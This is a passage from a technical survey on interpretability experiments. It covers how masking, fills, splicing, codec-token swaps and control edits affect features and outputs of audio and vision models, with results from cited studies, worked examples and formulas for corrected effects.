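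| Fill for the whole clip | AST, with SpecAugment | PANNs, without | PANNs, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Silence (1,100 clips) | Silence (1,100) | Music (1,100) |
| Mean | Mains hum (857) | Buzzer (273) | Sine wave (295) |
| Noise | White noise (969) | White noise (618) | Static (348) |

The table gives the most frequent top class and the number of clips that received it. The zero fill makes every clip the same input, so the count is always 1,100. Confidence in these labels varied a lot. On the zero fill, AST gave Silence a probability of 0.61, while the PANNs with SpecAugment gave Music 0.19.

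The mean fill holds each frequency at its average strength over the clip. This produces a drone, which explains labels such as Mains hum, whereas the mean colour of an image patch is usually dull. The fill itself could therefore activate a feature for electrical hum. Filling the entire recording and measuring the feature's activation quickly tests this.

### Movement off the straight line

García-Peguinho and colleagues also masked the clips partially, with 9,600 masks per clip that kept about half of the sound on average. They treated the scores for all 527 classes as one vector and drew a straight line from the scores for the fully filled clip to those for the original. They then measured how far the partly masked clip had moved along this line and how far it had moved away from it:

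$$\mathbf d = \mathbf v_{\text{orig}} - \mathbf v_{\text{full}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{(\mathbf v - \mathbf v_{\text{full}})\cdot \mathbf d}{\lVert \mathbf d\rVert^2}, \qquad d_\perp = \lVert \mathbf v - \mathbf v_{\text{full}} - \tau\,\mathbf d\rVert$$

Here **v** holds the scores for the partly masked clip, and τ runs from 0 at the fully filled clip to 1 at the original. In an invented example with two classes, dog and hum, the fully filled clip scores (0, 0), the original scores (8, 0), and a half-masked clip scores (4, 3). The half-masked scores are halfway along the line from the filled scores to the original scores, so τ is 0.5, and they lie 3 units off that line. Their total distance from the filled scores is 5, so the off-line share is 3/5, or 0.6. A method that tracks only the dog score would not detect the rise in hum.

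The off-line share averaged between 41 and 53 percent for AST, depending on the fill, and between 67 and 77 percent for the two PANNs. García-Peguinho and colleagues interpret this movement as a response to the fill that ordinary attribution methods cannot detect.

However, a perfect fill would also move the scores off the line. Suppose a clip contains a dog in the first half and a siren in the second, and scores (8, 8) for dog and siren. Removing the siren without any artifact would give (8, 0). Both scores rise together along the line from (0, 0) to (8, 8), so this correct result has an off-line share of 0.71. The reported percentages therefore don't measure how much of a change is an artifact.

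The two PANNs provide better evidence for an artifact because they differ only in SpecAugment, which zeroes stretches of the training input. With zero fill, the off-line movement varied about half as much in the version trained with SpecAugment (7.5 against 14.6), and it was much smaller when little of the clip remained. With the other fills, SpecAugment made little difference. Training on a fill thus seems to reduce its side effects, which is a reason to choose a fill that resembles the model's training data.

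A single feature has only one value, so it can only increase or decrease. But the same analysis would work for all the latents of an SAE together, and could show which latents a fill activates.

### Choosing a fill for audio

The finding that the choice of fill affects attributions goes back at least to *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, by Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020). They studied a convolutional network that detects singing in excerpts of about 1.6 seconds. Using a version of LIME for sound, they divided each spectrogram into ten segments and ranked the segments with each of five fills: zero, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's mean, and Gaussian noise. In seven of the eight excerpts with published rankings, no segment was among the top three for all five fills.

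To find out which fill gave the right answer, they built excerpts with singing in exactly three of the ten segments and kept the 656 that the network classified correctly. They left out the dataset-minimum fill, which had given unstable results.

| Fill | All three singing segments found | At least two found |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the excerpt | 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
| Noise | 18% | 80% |
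| Minimum of the excerpt | 7% | 63% |

Every fill did better than picking three segments at random, which would find all three in 0.8 percent of excerpts and at least two in 18 percent. Unlike the network's training data, the excerpts combined unaccompanied singing with accompaniment alone, and Mishra and colleagues think this lowered the scores.

Zero does not always stand for silence. In a logarithmic spectrogram, values can be negative, so filling a quiet passage with zeros can make it louder. A researcher who masks a spectrogram should therefore find out which value the model receives for actual silence.

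Later results do not support a single best fill. Filling with the mean worked best for this singing detector, but it produced hums and tones in the 2026 study, and in the benchmark described below, the better of two fills depended on the task.

### The pattern of the mask

Li and colleagues tested whether it matters how the masked time is distributed. They blanked out either one continuous stretch or every other short interval in 10-second clips, and measured the mean average precision (mAP) of four networks that recognise sound events. mAP is 1 when a network ranks all clips containing an event above all clips without it.

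| Edit | AST | CNN with transformer | ResNet-50 | CNN with recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0.382 | 0.406 |
| One gap of 4 s | 0.360 | 0.349 | 0.313 | 0.357 |
| One gap of 5 s, in the middle | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.299 | 0.339 |
| Every other 1 s | 0.321 | 0.292 | 0.237 | 0.308 |
| Every other 0.5 s | 0.236 | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.213 |
| Every other 0.25 s | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.067 |
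| Every other 0.125 s | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Remaining 0.25 s pieces joined | 0.313 | 0.305 | 0.277 | 0.314 |

A single gap of 4 or 5 seconds lowered mAP by about 6 or 8 percentage points. Repeated gaps of a quarter of a second also removed half of the clip, but they almost destroyed recognition. When Li and colleagues joined the remaining pieces into a 5-second clip, most of the performance returned. The repeated blank gaps therefore caused most of the loss, since the pieces still contained enough information and the abrupt joins between them did little harm.

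Li and colleagues suggest that performance collapses when a gap is longer than the stretch of sound that a network's convolutions cover. This does not fit their own results well, since a 5-second gap is far longer and did much less damage. Alternatively, regularly alternating sound and blank may resemble a new rhythm or texture, which would distort the whole clip instead of one part.

The number and spacing of the gaps matter as well as their total length. If a researcher silences twenty short bird calls in one edit and a bird feature falls to zero, the gaps themselves may have contributed to the fall. Silencing the calls one at a time avoids this problem but misses redundancy, where the remaining calls are enough to keep the feature active.

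Human hearing is a poor guide to which edits are harmless. *The Intelligibility of Interrupted Speech* reports that people understand speech better when interruptions are very rapid than when they come at a medium rate, because they still hear several parts of each word. The four networks only got worse as the gaps became shorter. *Effects of Stimulus Complexity on the Phonemic Restoration Effect* confirms that people also understand interrupted speech better when noise fills the gaps than when they are silent. These studies tested speech comprehension, not sound event recognition, but a recording that sounds natural to a researcher may still be very unusual input for a model.

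In another test, Li and colleagues masked exactly the intervals in which annotators had marked an event. The networks still reached an mAP between 0.18 and 0.20, about half the original figure. They probably inferred the event from other sounds in the clip, as traffic noise might suggest a car horn. A feature labelled "car horn" could likewise respond partly to traffic, and silencing only the horn would then leave the feature partly active.

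### Searching for the interval that matters

A researcher who doesn't know which interval drives a feature can mask many combinations of intervals and fit a simple model to the results. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, tested this approach on recordings where the location of the target sound is known. They cut each recording into 100-millisecond segments and made about 3,000 copies, each with 20 to 40 percent of the recording masked in blocks of one, three or five segments. They ran the classifier on every copy, then fitted a second model to predict the classifier's score from the list of masked segments. The second model's weights or importance values score each segment. To study an internal feature, a researcher would fit the second model to the feature's activation instead of the classifier's score.

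They compared these scores with the annotations using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a segment inside the target sound scores higher than one outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Random forests, which can represent interactions between segments, did better than both types of linear model on all five tasks, as one would expect if segments can substitute for one another or matter only in combination.

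For a classifier that detects the spoken word "little", the AUC was close to 1 with every method. It was lower for bass drum hits, mainly because the annotations included each hit's long, nearly silent tail. When Bolaños and colleagues counted only the first quarter of a second of each hit, the best method's AUC was also close to 1. Noise was the better fill for drums, while zeros were better for speech, music and dogs. The last three tasks used the same AST classifier, so the best fill may depend more on the model than on the sound.

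The method also found a cause that the researchers had planted. They added coughs to all the "happy" utterances in a dataset of emotional speech and trained a classifier on it. The method identified the segments that contained coughs with an AUC of 0.92. However, the tests used only 44 to 71 recordings per task, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly.

Bolaños and colleagues ran a version of the deletion test in which they masked the segments that each method ranked highest and measured the fall in the classifier's score. By this measure, a linear method called SHAP was the best for drums, although it was the worst at locating them when compared with the annotations. A large fall after masking is therefore weak evidence that a method has located the right interval.

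### Silencing single words

Segments of fixed length often cut through words. *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023) instead zeroes segments that match annotated phonemes, and Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, do the same with whole words. They align the transcript, silence one word at a time, and subtract the new class probability from the original. They give the results for a voice command that the model understood correctly as having the action "increase", the object "heat" and the location "bedroom":

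| Fall in probability when silencing | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

The largest number in each row belongs to the expected word. As in the drinking example, the drops for "increase" add up to more than the whole (1.215). Silencing "the" lowered the probability of "increase" slightly more than silencing "turn" did, although "the" doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower the heat. This may be because the gap itself disrupted the model's processing, or because the mask cut off the end of "up".

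Small alignment errors are common. In *Tradition or Innovation* (2024), the median error at word boundaries in read sentences was 12.5 milliseconds for the Montreal Forced Aligner and 23.5 milliseconds for WhisperX. Pastor and colleagues use WhisperX when a dataset has no timestamps, and its median error is slightly more than the step between two Whisper frames. Checking the boundaries by ear, or repeating the test with a slightly wider mask, would show whether a result depends on these errors.

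Across a set of commands, silencing the words ranked highest for the action lowered its probability by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.29 for randomly ranked words. When Pastor and colleagues kept only the top words, the probability fell by 0.16, compared with 0.47 for random words. The advantage was smaller for emotions, where keeping only the top words lowered the probability by 0.31, perhaps because emotion is expressed throughout the utterance. These tests silence words in the same way as the method that ranked them, so an artifact of silence could improve the ranking's score.

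A model can still guess a silenced word. HuBERT learned by predicting labels for masked stretches of audio from the sound around them, so a phoneme latent in a late layer might stay active throughout a silenced phoneme. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) handles a similar problem in speech recognisers by silencing a single word and subtracting what the model would predict without the audio. As a check, it repeats the analysis on 62 of 92 words that the models would have been unlikely to guess. A researcher testing a phoneme latent could also choose words that are hard to guess from the sentence, such as surnames or numbers.

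## Splicing in audio from another recording

Silencing a surname tests whether a feature depends on there being some sound in that position. Replacing "Martin" with "Dawson" from another recording of the same speaker tests whether the feature responds to that name or to any surname. The result depends on the replacement, as it does with image patches. Replacing "Martin" with "Dawson" would remove the cause of a latent for the sound "m", but replacing it with "Marvin" would not.

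A splice fills the interval with real speech, so it avoids the false pause that silence creates. However, it adds a join at each end and introduces any other differences between the two recordings.

### How to splice an interval

For an internal feature, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the recipient recording and record the feature's activation at every frame.
2. Use a forced aligner to find the start and end of the interval, and of the segment to take from the donor.
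3. Choose a donor that differs in the content under test but has the same speaker, microphone, room and, if possible, neighbouring sounds.
4. Make the donor segment exactly as long as the interval.
5. Match its loudness and background noise to the recipient.
6. Paste it in with a cross-fade of about 20 milliseconds at each end.
7. Run the model on the result and subtract the new activation from the original one, at frames chosen in advance.
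8. Repeat with other donors, and with the two recordings' roles reversed.

The formula for mixing the two waveforms is the same as for other fills, except that the fill is the donor's waveform multiplied by a gain g:

$$g = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(\text{speech around the interval})}{\mathrm{rms}(\text{speech around the donor segment})}$$

The gain is computed from the surrounding speech for the same reason as in colour matching. Computing it from the words themselves would make a shouted word as quiet as the one it replaces.

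Even a smooth cross-fade can change the loudness. Halfway through, each recording has a weight of one half, so it contributes a quarter of its power. Two unrelated sounds of equal power then combine to half the power of either one, a dip of 3 decibels. Cosine and sine weights avoid this dip, but they produce a 3-decibel bump if the two recordings are identical, as when a researcher splices a recording into itself as a control.

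A donor segment longer than the one it replaces delays every sound after it. If it is 50 milliseconds too long, later sounds reach Whisper's encoder two and a half frames late. A feature read at a fixed frame would then change because that frame contains a different sound. Renumbering the frames cannot correct the remaining half-frame shift. Stretching or compressing the donor fixes its length but changes its rhythm, so a donor of nearly the right length is better.

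Good donor audio can be scarce. In *End-to-end speech recognition modeling from de-identified data*, Flechl, Yin and colleagues (2022) took about 1,000 hours of medical conversations and replaced names, dates and other private details with similar words from elsewhere in the recordings. They could splice only 17 percent of the affected turns when the replacement had to come from the same speaker, but 66 percent when they allowed other speakers as a fallback.

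### Traces of the edit

A fade removes the click of an abrupt cut, but it does not hide a change of room or microphone. In the medical recordings, the doctor carried the device and everyone else spoke from further away, so a splice between speakers could change the echo and background noise in the middle of a sentence. In a large room, the echo of the removed word also continues under the words that follow it, while the echo of the inserted audio stops at the cut.

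Neighbouring sounds also affect each other, which is known as coarticulation. Speakers round their lips during the "s" of "soup" to prepare for the vowel, so this "s" differs from the one in "seat". If a splice replaces the vowel, the sound before the join may still carry traces of it. These traces could keep a feature for the original vowel partly active, and another feature could respond to the mismatch. Splicing during a pause, or during the brief silence before a "p", "t" or "k", reduces the problem.

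The mismatch may affect more than the frames at the join. *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects* (2024) reports that a speech model's internal representations encode several successive speech sounds at once.

Research on detecting manipulated speech shows that models can pick up such traces. Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, trained a small network to find synthetic speech inside genuine recordings, using activations from WavLM, a speech encoder whose weights they kept fixed. They then spliced 400 milliseconds of genuine speech into other genuine recordings of the same speaker. The network's false-alarm rate rose from 2.89 percent on unedited recordings to 25.63 percent on the spliced ones.

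Because WavLM's weights stayed fixed, its activations must already carry information about the edit. Su and colleagues point out that the experiment does not show which artifact the network used. In the network's training recordings, joins usually marked synthetic speech, so detecting them would have helped it classify the recordings. When training included genuine splices, the false-alarm rate fell to 5.48 percent. But at the same threshold, the share of synthetic speech it missed rose from 8.98 to 22.31 percent, which suggests that it had relied partly on joins. At a stricter threshold, the misses did not clearly increase.

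A detector can also compare the sound on either side of a join. In *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes*, Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to judge whether two pieces of audio have the same origin, then slid two adjacent half-second windows along each recording and compared them. Although the network was never trained on spliced recordings, it separated them from genuine ones with an AUC of 80 percent when the inserts came from speech generators used in its training, and 69 percent when they came from new generators, where chance is 50. All the inserts were synthetic, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method detects splices between two real recordings.

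Speech recognisers seem to tolerate joins better. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (2022) tested speech cut into short pieces with faded joins, and found that the discontinuities did not affect the results. Flechl and colleagues trained one recogniser on the original conversations and another on conversations with splices from any speaker. The recognisers' word error rates on unedited speech were 11.8 and 12.0 percent, respectively.

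These results concern transcripts, and the second comes from a recogniser trained on splices. A join can leave a model's transcript unchanged even though some of the model's features respond to it. The WavLM result is therefore the better guide for an experiment on features.

### A splicing test on internal units

A search found only one experiment that used splicing to test features inside an audio model, and it tested ordinary units rather than SAE latents. In *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems*, Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani (2021) investigated how much of the surrounding sound affects each unit of DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser with two convolutional and five recurrent layers.

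They cut 6,184 segments of equal length from recorded speech and joined them in two random orders, with 20-millisecond cross-fades, so that each segment appeared twice with different neighbours. At each moment relative to the start of a segment, they correlated a unit's activations in the first order with those in the second, across all the segments. The correlation is 1 if the activation depends only on the segment, and near 0 if sound from outside the segment determines it.

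They repeated this with 23 segment lengths, from 20 milliseconds to 2.48 seconds. A unit's integration window is the shortest length at which the peak correlation reaches 0.75. The median was 58 milliseconds in the first convolutional layer and 592 milliseconds in the last recurrent layer. In an untrained copy of the network, the medians of the recurrent layers were between 167 and 204 milliseconds, so training produced most of the difference between these layers.

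These windows determine how long a splice has to be. If a researcher replaces a 200-millisecond syllable and measures a unit with a 592-millisecond window, the recipient's original speech still influences the activation, even when the window is centered on the syllable. A small region effect could then mean the splice was too short. Replacing the whole word or phrase would test this.

The experiment keeps a segment and changes its surroundings, whereas a region intervention changes the segment and keeps its surroundings. The experiment therefore shows how far a unit's input extends in time, but not which sounds activate the unit. Both random orders contain joins, so a response to joins that was the same for every segment would not lower the correlation. *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within constrained temporal windows* applied the same design to real neurons and found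 very similar results when one of the two contexts was the segment's natural one, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Replacing single words in speech language models

In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment that edited words and short phrases but measured model outputs. They tested how much a correctly transcribed word depends on its own stretch of sound. They used the Montreal Forced Aligner to locate 8,927 targets, each one to four words long, in lectures, meetings and audiobooks. They replaced each target with silence, using 20-millisecond cross-fades, and repeated the test with noise and music, but did not splice in other speech.

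To score a word, they gave the model the correct transcript up to that word and compared the probabilities of the word's tokens with the original audio x and the edited audio x̃:

$$\mathrm{AEC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \log \frac{p(b_t \mid b_{<t},\, x)}{p(b_t \mid b_{<t},\, \tilde x)}$$

K is the number of tokens in the word, b_t is one of these tokens, and b_{<t} is the correct text before it. Both runs use the same preceding text, so an earlier transcription error cannot affect the comparison. In an invented example, the probabilities of a word's two tokens fall from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.4. The ratios are 3 and 2, and the average of their natural logarithms is 0.90, which corresponds to a factor of 2.4.

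The drop was mostly confined to the edited words. It exceeded a factor of two for 69.8 percent of them, but for only 1.33 percent of unedited words at least two words away. This check excludes the words right next to the edit, where coarticulation and alignment errors would matter most.

Sailor and colleagues then counted the correctly transcribed single words whose probability had fallen by a factor of two or less:

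| Model | Correct words with a small drop | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 33.1% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 33.8% | 7.2% |
| Whisper-v3 | 36.4% | 9.8% |
| Voxtral Small | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 43.7% | 5.2% |
| MERaLiON-3-ASR | 48.7% | 8.1% |

The figures are averages over the three kinds of speech. The share of words that depended little on their own sound has no clear relation to accuracy. Granite made the fewest errors but had the second-highest share.

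These percentages depend on the threshold. For example, even a fall from 0.98 to 0.50 in the probability of a one-token word counts as a small drop. A second result does not depend on a threshold. The models transcribed the edited recordings freely, and the researchers sorted the originally correct targets into five equal groups by the size of the drop. The new transcripts still contained 76 to 83 percent of the targets in the group with the smallest drops, depending on the type of speech, and about 1 percent of those in the group with the largest drops.

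If a word still appears in the transcript after its audio is silenced, the model may have filled it in from its knowledge of language, or the audio of neighbouring words may still contain some of its sound. Splicing in a different word would test the first explanation more directly. If the transcript still says "Martin" after "Dawson" has replaced it in the audio, the model has followed the surrounding words despite clear evidence for a different name. The equivalent result for a feature inside the model would be a "Martin" latent that stays active while "Dawson" plays.

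### Swapping codec tokens over a word

Speech generators allow an edit closer to the token swaps in vision transformers. Many represent sound with a neural codec, a network that compresses each short frame of audio into a stack of discrete tokens and can decode the tokens back into a waveform. Replacing an interval's tokens before decoding changes that interval without cutting the waveform.

Vigneaux and Cole (2026), in *Steering Intonational Tunes in Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, used this edit to find out where two speech generators, CSM and Fish Audio S2, determine intonation. In both, a large transformer called the backbone produces the first token of each frame (level 0), and a smaller "depth model" produces the rest. The researchers generated 90 pairs of utterances per system. Each pair had the same words and voice, but one prompt ended in a full stop and the other in a question mark.

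They swapped the tokens over the final word and measured how far its pitch contour moved towards the donor's. They expressed this shift as a share of the average gap between questions and statements, like ρ in activation patching.

| Taken from the donor over the final word | CSM | Fish Audio S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 tokens | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| All other tokens | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Level 0 tokens, with the depth model run again | 0.01 | 0.11 |
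| Backbone's internal state, with the depth model run again | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Activation patching, shown in the last row, moved the pitch as far as swapping the finished tokens did. The backbone's state therefore carries the difference between statement and question to the depth model.

The zero in the first row is weak evidence about what the level 0 tokens represent. In CSM, swapping level 0 changed the final word's spectrogram by only 1.7 decibels on average, compared with 11.3 decibels for the other levels, and an edit that hardly changes the sound can't change the pitch. Vigneaux and Cole therefore also reran the depth model with the donor's level 0 tokens. This changed most of the tokens the model produced, but not the pitch.

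Two versions of a word rarely last the same number of frames. If the word has n_r frames in the recipient and n_d in the donor, the researchers swap only

$$w = \min(n_r,\, n_d)$$

frames, counted back from the end of the word in both recordings. Suppose the recipient's word has nine frames and the donor's has eight. The donor's eight frames replace the recipient's last eight, and the recipient's first frame stays. The recording keeps its length, so nothing after the word shifts. In CSM, each frame lasts 80 milliseconds and the paired words differed by 0.9 frames on average, so this rule left out very little.

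The last quarter of the swapped frames, about two frames, produced most of the effect in CSM because the two versions differ almost entirely there. Questions and statements differed in pitch by only 0.08 at the start of the final word, on a scale based on human hearing, and by 1.89 at the end. Replacing the early frames therefore barely changed the pitch. This result shows where donor and recipient differ, and does not mean that the start of a word is unimportant for intonation. In human recordings, the researchers expect the two melodies to differ at the start of the word as well.

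This also makes the result sensitive to small alignment errors. For Fish Audio S2, a slightly wrong frame rate made the swapped window end one frame early in 73 percent of the recordings. The researchers think this may partly explain why the swap reached only 0.91.

Token swaps also introduce artifacts. In Fish Audio S2, the other levels encode what level 0 leaves out, so a level 0 token from another recording doesn't match the tokens at the other levels. Swapping level 0 tokens raised the word error rate from 13.0 to 22.8 percent but barely changed the pitch. These measurements were all made on the generated sound. To test a feature of a speech encoder, a researcher could decode both the edited and unedited tokens, run the encoder on each output, and compare the results.

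### Removing one sound from a mixture

Splicing over a time interval, like silencing it, removes every sound in the interval, and a frequency mask can't separate sounds that share frequencies. In *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, Zhang, Li and Du (2026) avoid this problem by making their own mixtures of two or three short clips, such as a cat, a car horn and laughter, and later leaving one out. The remaining sounds keep their loudness and timing, and there are no joins.

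They asked eight audio-language models whether a certain sound was present and recorded the margin M, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They then removed the sound in question, and separately each of the others. Every version that still contains the sound should get a higher margin than the version without it, so the following difference should be positive:

$$H = \min(\text{margins with the sound present}) - \text{margin with the sound removed}$$

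In one example, Qwen3-Omni-30B correctly reported a creaking door in a mixture with footsteps, with a margin of 3.63. Removing the door lowered the margin, as expected, to 2.87, but removing the footsteps lowered it further, to 0.88, so H is 0.88 − 2.87 = −1.99. The margin for the door was therefore higher when the audio contained only footsteps than when it contained only the door.

Across 3,456 mixtures per model, H was zero or negative for 6.3 percent of the 18,911 correct answers. Checking only whether the margin fell when the sound was removed would have missed 42.5 percent of these cases. The share of correct answers with zero or negative H rose from 4.9 to 8.4 percent as the sound became quieter relative to the others, even among mixtures that the models answered correctly at every level. Removing a sound also makes a recording quieter, but the rise remained when Zhang and colleagues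 restored the original loudness.

These results concern a model's answers, but the same test applies directly to features. To test whether a latent detects creaking doors, a researcher would remove each sound in turn, not only the door. This requires a separate track for each sound, which real recordings rarely have. Source-separation software can estimate the tracks, but any traces of a removed sound that it leaves behind may keep the latent active.

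### Keeping the words and changing the delivery

A feature for anger or hesitation may depend on pitch, rhythm and loudness across a whole sentence. Splicing in one angry word from another recording would change the delivery only briefly and break the melody at both joins. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) therefore changes the delivery of entire utterances. The researchers used a speech generator to produce each of 189 sentences in two emotions with the same words. They also produced pairs of conversations that share a transcript but in which the user becomes frustrated at different points.

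They gave audio-language models one version and two possible replies, and asked which reply suited the way the user had spoken. With a prompt that pointed to the user's emotion, the best model, Gemini-3-Pro, chose correctly for 65.3 percent of the single sentences. When it had to match both versions to their replies, it reached 91.0 percent. The model therefore had access to the information, but its answer often did not depend on it when it heard only one version. A latent could also differ clearly between two deliveries when the model's answers do not.

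The changes in delivery were not always clear to people either. Seven independent listeners scored between 54 and 72 percent on the single sentences. On the conversations, where they could hear the emotion change, people scored between 87.5 and 93.9 percent, while no model exceeded 54.5 percent when it heard one version at a time. If a feature does not react to a pair of single sentences, the two versions may sound too similar. Asking listeners to identify the emotion first would exclude such pairs.

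To check whether synthetic speech had caused the results, Miller and colleagues repeated the single-sentence test with human recordings. The models' patterns of success and failure were much the same, with rank correlations above 0.9.

Regenerating the whole sentence avoids the joins but loses the timing that a splice preserves. An angry version may be shorter, so frame 200 can fall on a different word. The researcher then has to align the two versions and compare the feature word by word, for example by its maximum within each word. Pauses, breaths and background noise can also differ. Generating several versions of each emotion would show whether the feature changes with the emotion or varies even between versions of the same emotion.

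## Separating the region's effect from the edit's effect

A control edit repeats the procedure but leaves out the change under test. Comparing several versions of the same emotion is one example, and similar controls exist for every edit to an image or recording.

### Control edits

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same edit on random regions of equal size | The feature responds to the edit wherever it is made |
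| An edit that changes no content | The feature responds to the processing, such as compression or a join |
| Several fills | The feature responds to one particular fill |
| Several donors | The feature responds to something else in one donor |
| Unrelated features | The edit disrupts the model as a whole |

A random region should have the same size and alignment to the patch grid as the target, and must not overlap it. Equal size does not guarantee an equal change, because blacking out a white cloud alters the pixels more than blacking out a dark road. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem in edits to SAE features by comparing a large set at strength 0.5 with a smaller set at strength 2.0, because these edits changed the activations by the same amount. Researchers can similarly choose random regions whose patch tokens change about as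 much as the target's before the first attention layer.

The location of the readout can also bias this control. Sharma read each latent at the target patch, whether blurring that patch or a random one. Distant pixels usually influence a convolutional feature less, so the random blur could have a smaller effect even if the latent responded only to blur. A better control is to edit the target patch but keep its content, for example by replacing one wheel with another.

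A researcher can edit an input without changing its content by passing an original image through the inpainter's encoder and decoder, or by splicing a recording into itself. The spliced recording has no change of voice or room at the join, but splicing in a second take of the same word adds some of that mismatch. For activation patching, the researcher copies activations between two runs on the same input, which has no effect if the code is correct.

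Comparing different fills is most useful when their flaws differ. Black, grey and mean colour all produce a flat square, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the region, rather than the edit, caused the effect. The unrelated features used as controls should be active on the same input because of something outside the region, and the researcher should choose them before making the edit.

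### Why one random region is not enough

Kadir and Sonntag show how much a random control can vary in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026). They studied attention heads in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, not image regions. In one test, they forced a set of 100 heads to attend to one of four pictures and measured how far this moved the model's answer towards that picture. They selected twelve sets, using every combination of the settings from two earlier studies. These sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and 0.84. Each earlier study had used a single random set, which could have made almost any selected set look good or useless, depending on which heads were drawn.

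With many random edits, the researcher can rank the target among them. If b of M random edits have an effect at least as large as the target's, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{M+1}$$

The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random edits and 0.004 with 250. For one patch in a grid of 196, the researcher can test all 195 others, which gives a minimum of 0.005.

### The corrected effect

The rank shows whether the target stands out, but not by how much. For that, the researcher subtracts the average effect of the matched regions. For input x_n with target region R and matched regions R_1 to R_M, the corrected effect is

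$$C_n = \Delta_k(x_n; R, v) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \Delta_k(x_n; R_m, v)$$

The average over N inputs, with a 95 percent confidence interval, is

$$\bar C \pm t_{N-1}\,\frac{s_C}{\sqrt N}$$

where s_C is the standard deviation of the C_n and t_{N−1} is about 2 for more than 20 inputs. The sample size is the number of inputs, not the number of edits. Twenty matched regions in one photograph make C_n more precise, but they do not show how the feature behaves on other photographs. Ten frames from one video also count as roughly one input.

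Kadir and Sonntag used the same kind of subtraction in another test. They hid one picture in a grid of four from a set of heads, and measured how much more the answer's probability fell when they hid the correct picture than when they hid another of equal size. The difference was 0.38 for the best set and, on average, within 0.002 of zero for random sets.

The subtraction is valid only if the edit causes an artifact of the same size in both places and the matched regions contain no evidence for the feature. If a matched region covers a dog's second ear, the corrected effect of the first ear will be too small. The correction also fails when the artifact alone brings the feature close to zero, in which case a gentler edit is necessary. If a black square anywhere lowers an activation from 8.0 to 0.2, the corrected effect cannot exceed 0.2, however much the feature depends on the target.

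### When three edits disagree

Suppose an SAE latent seems to detect wall clocks. A researcher takes 25 photographs of living rooms, each with a clock covering nine patches, and reads the latent at the class token, where its average activation is 8.0. The researcher removes the clock in three ways and makes the same edits to 20 matched regions in each photograph.

| Invented effects | Clock | Matched regions | Corrected effect | 95% interval |
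|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Inpainting | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Token dropping | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.4 |

The raw effects in the first column have two possible explanations. The latent might depend mostly on the clock, and inpainting shows a small effect because the inpainter often draws a new clock. Or the latent might depend only slightly on the clock, and black squares suppress the latent.

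The matched regions support the second reading, because a black square lowers the activation by 4.5 even where there is no clock. After correction, removing the clock lowers the activation by about a fifth with each of the three edits. The other controls also fit this reading. Blackout lowers 20 unrelated features by 40 percent on average, compared with 2 percent for inpainting. Passing the photographs through the inpainter's encoder and decoder lowers the latent's activation by only 0.1, and none of the fills contains a clock.

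A different result for the matched regions would have reversed the conclusion. If black squares elsewhere had lowered the activation by only 0.3, the corrected effect of blackout would have been 5.7, and the researcher would have needed to look more closely at the inpainted images. If many of them had contained a new clock, the researcher would have had good reason to trust the larger figure.

### A fill that mattered on one task

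Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, compared three fills on three tasks, measuring Qwen3-VL-4B's answers rather than its internal features. They replaced each whole photograph with noise, black or white, then copied in the activations of the question's text tokens from a run on the original photograph. The table gives the resulting share of correct answers.

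| Task | Photographs | Noise | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 144 | 81.9% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Judging how two objects are placed | 1,361 | 94.9% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Locating an object | 1,897 | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.1% |

The choice of fill changed the results by less than one percentage point on the two spatial tasks, but by almost ten points on recognition, a difference of 14 photographs. The recognition result also depended on the question, with 99.3 percent of answers correct under the noise fill when the prompt listed the possible answers. A fill that makes no difference for one feature may therefore distort the results for another.

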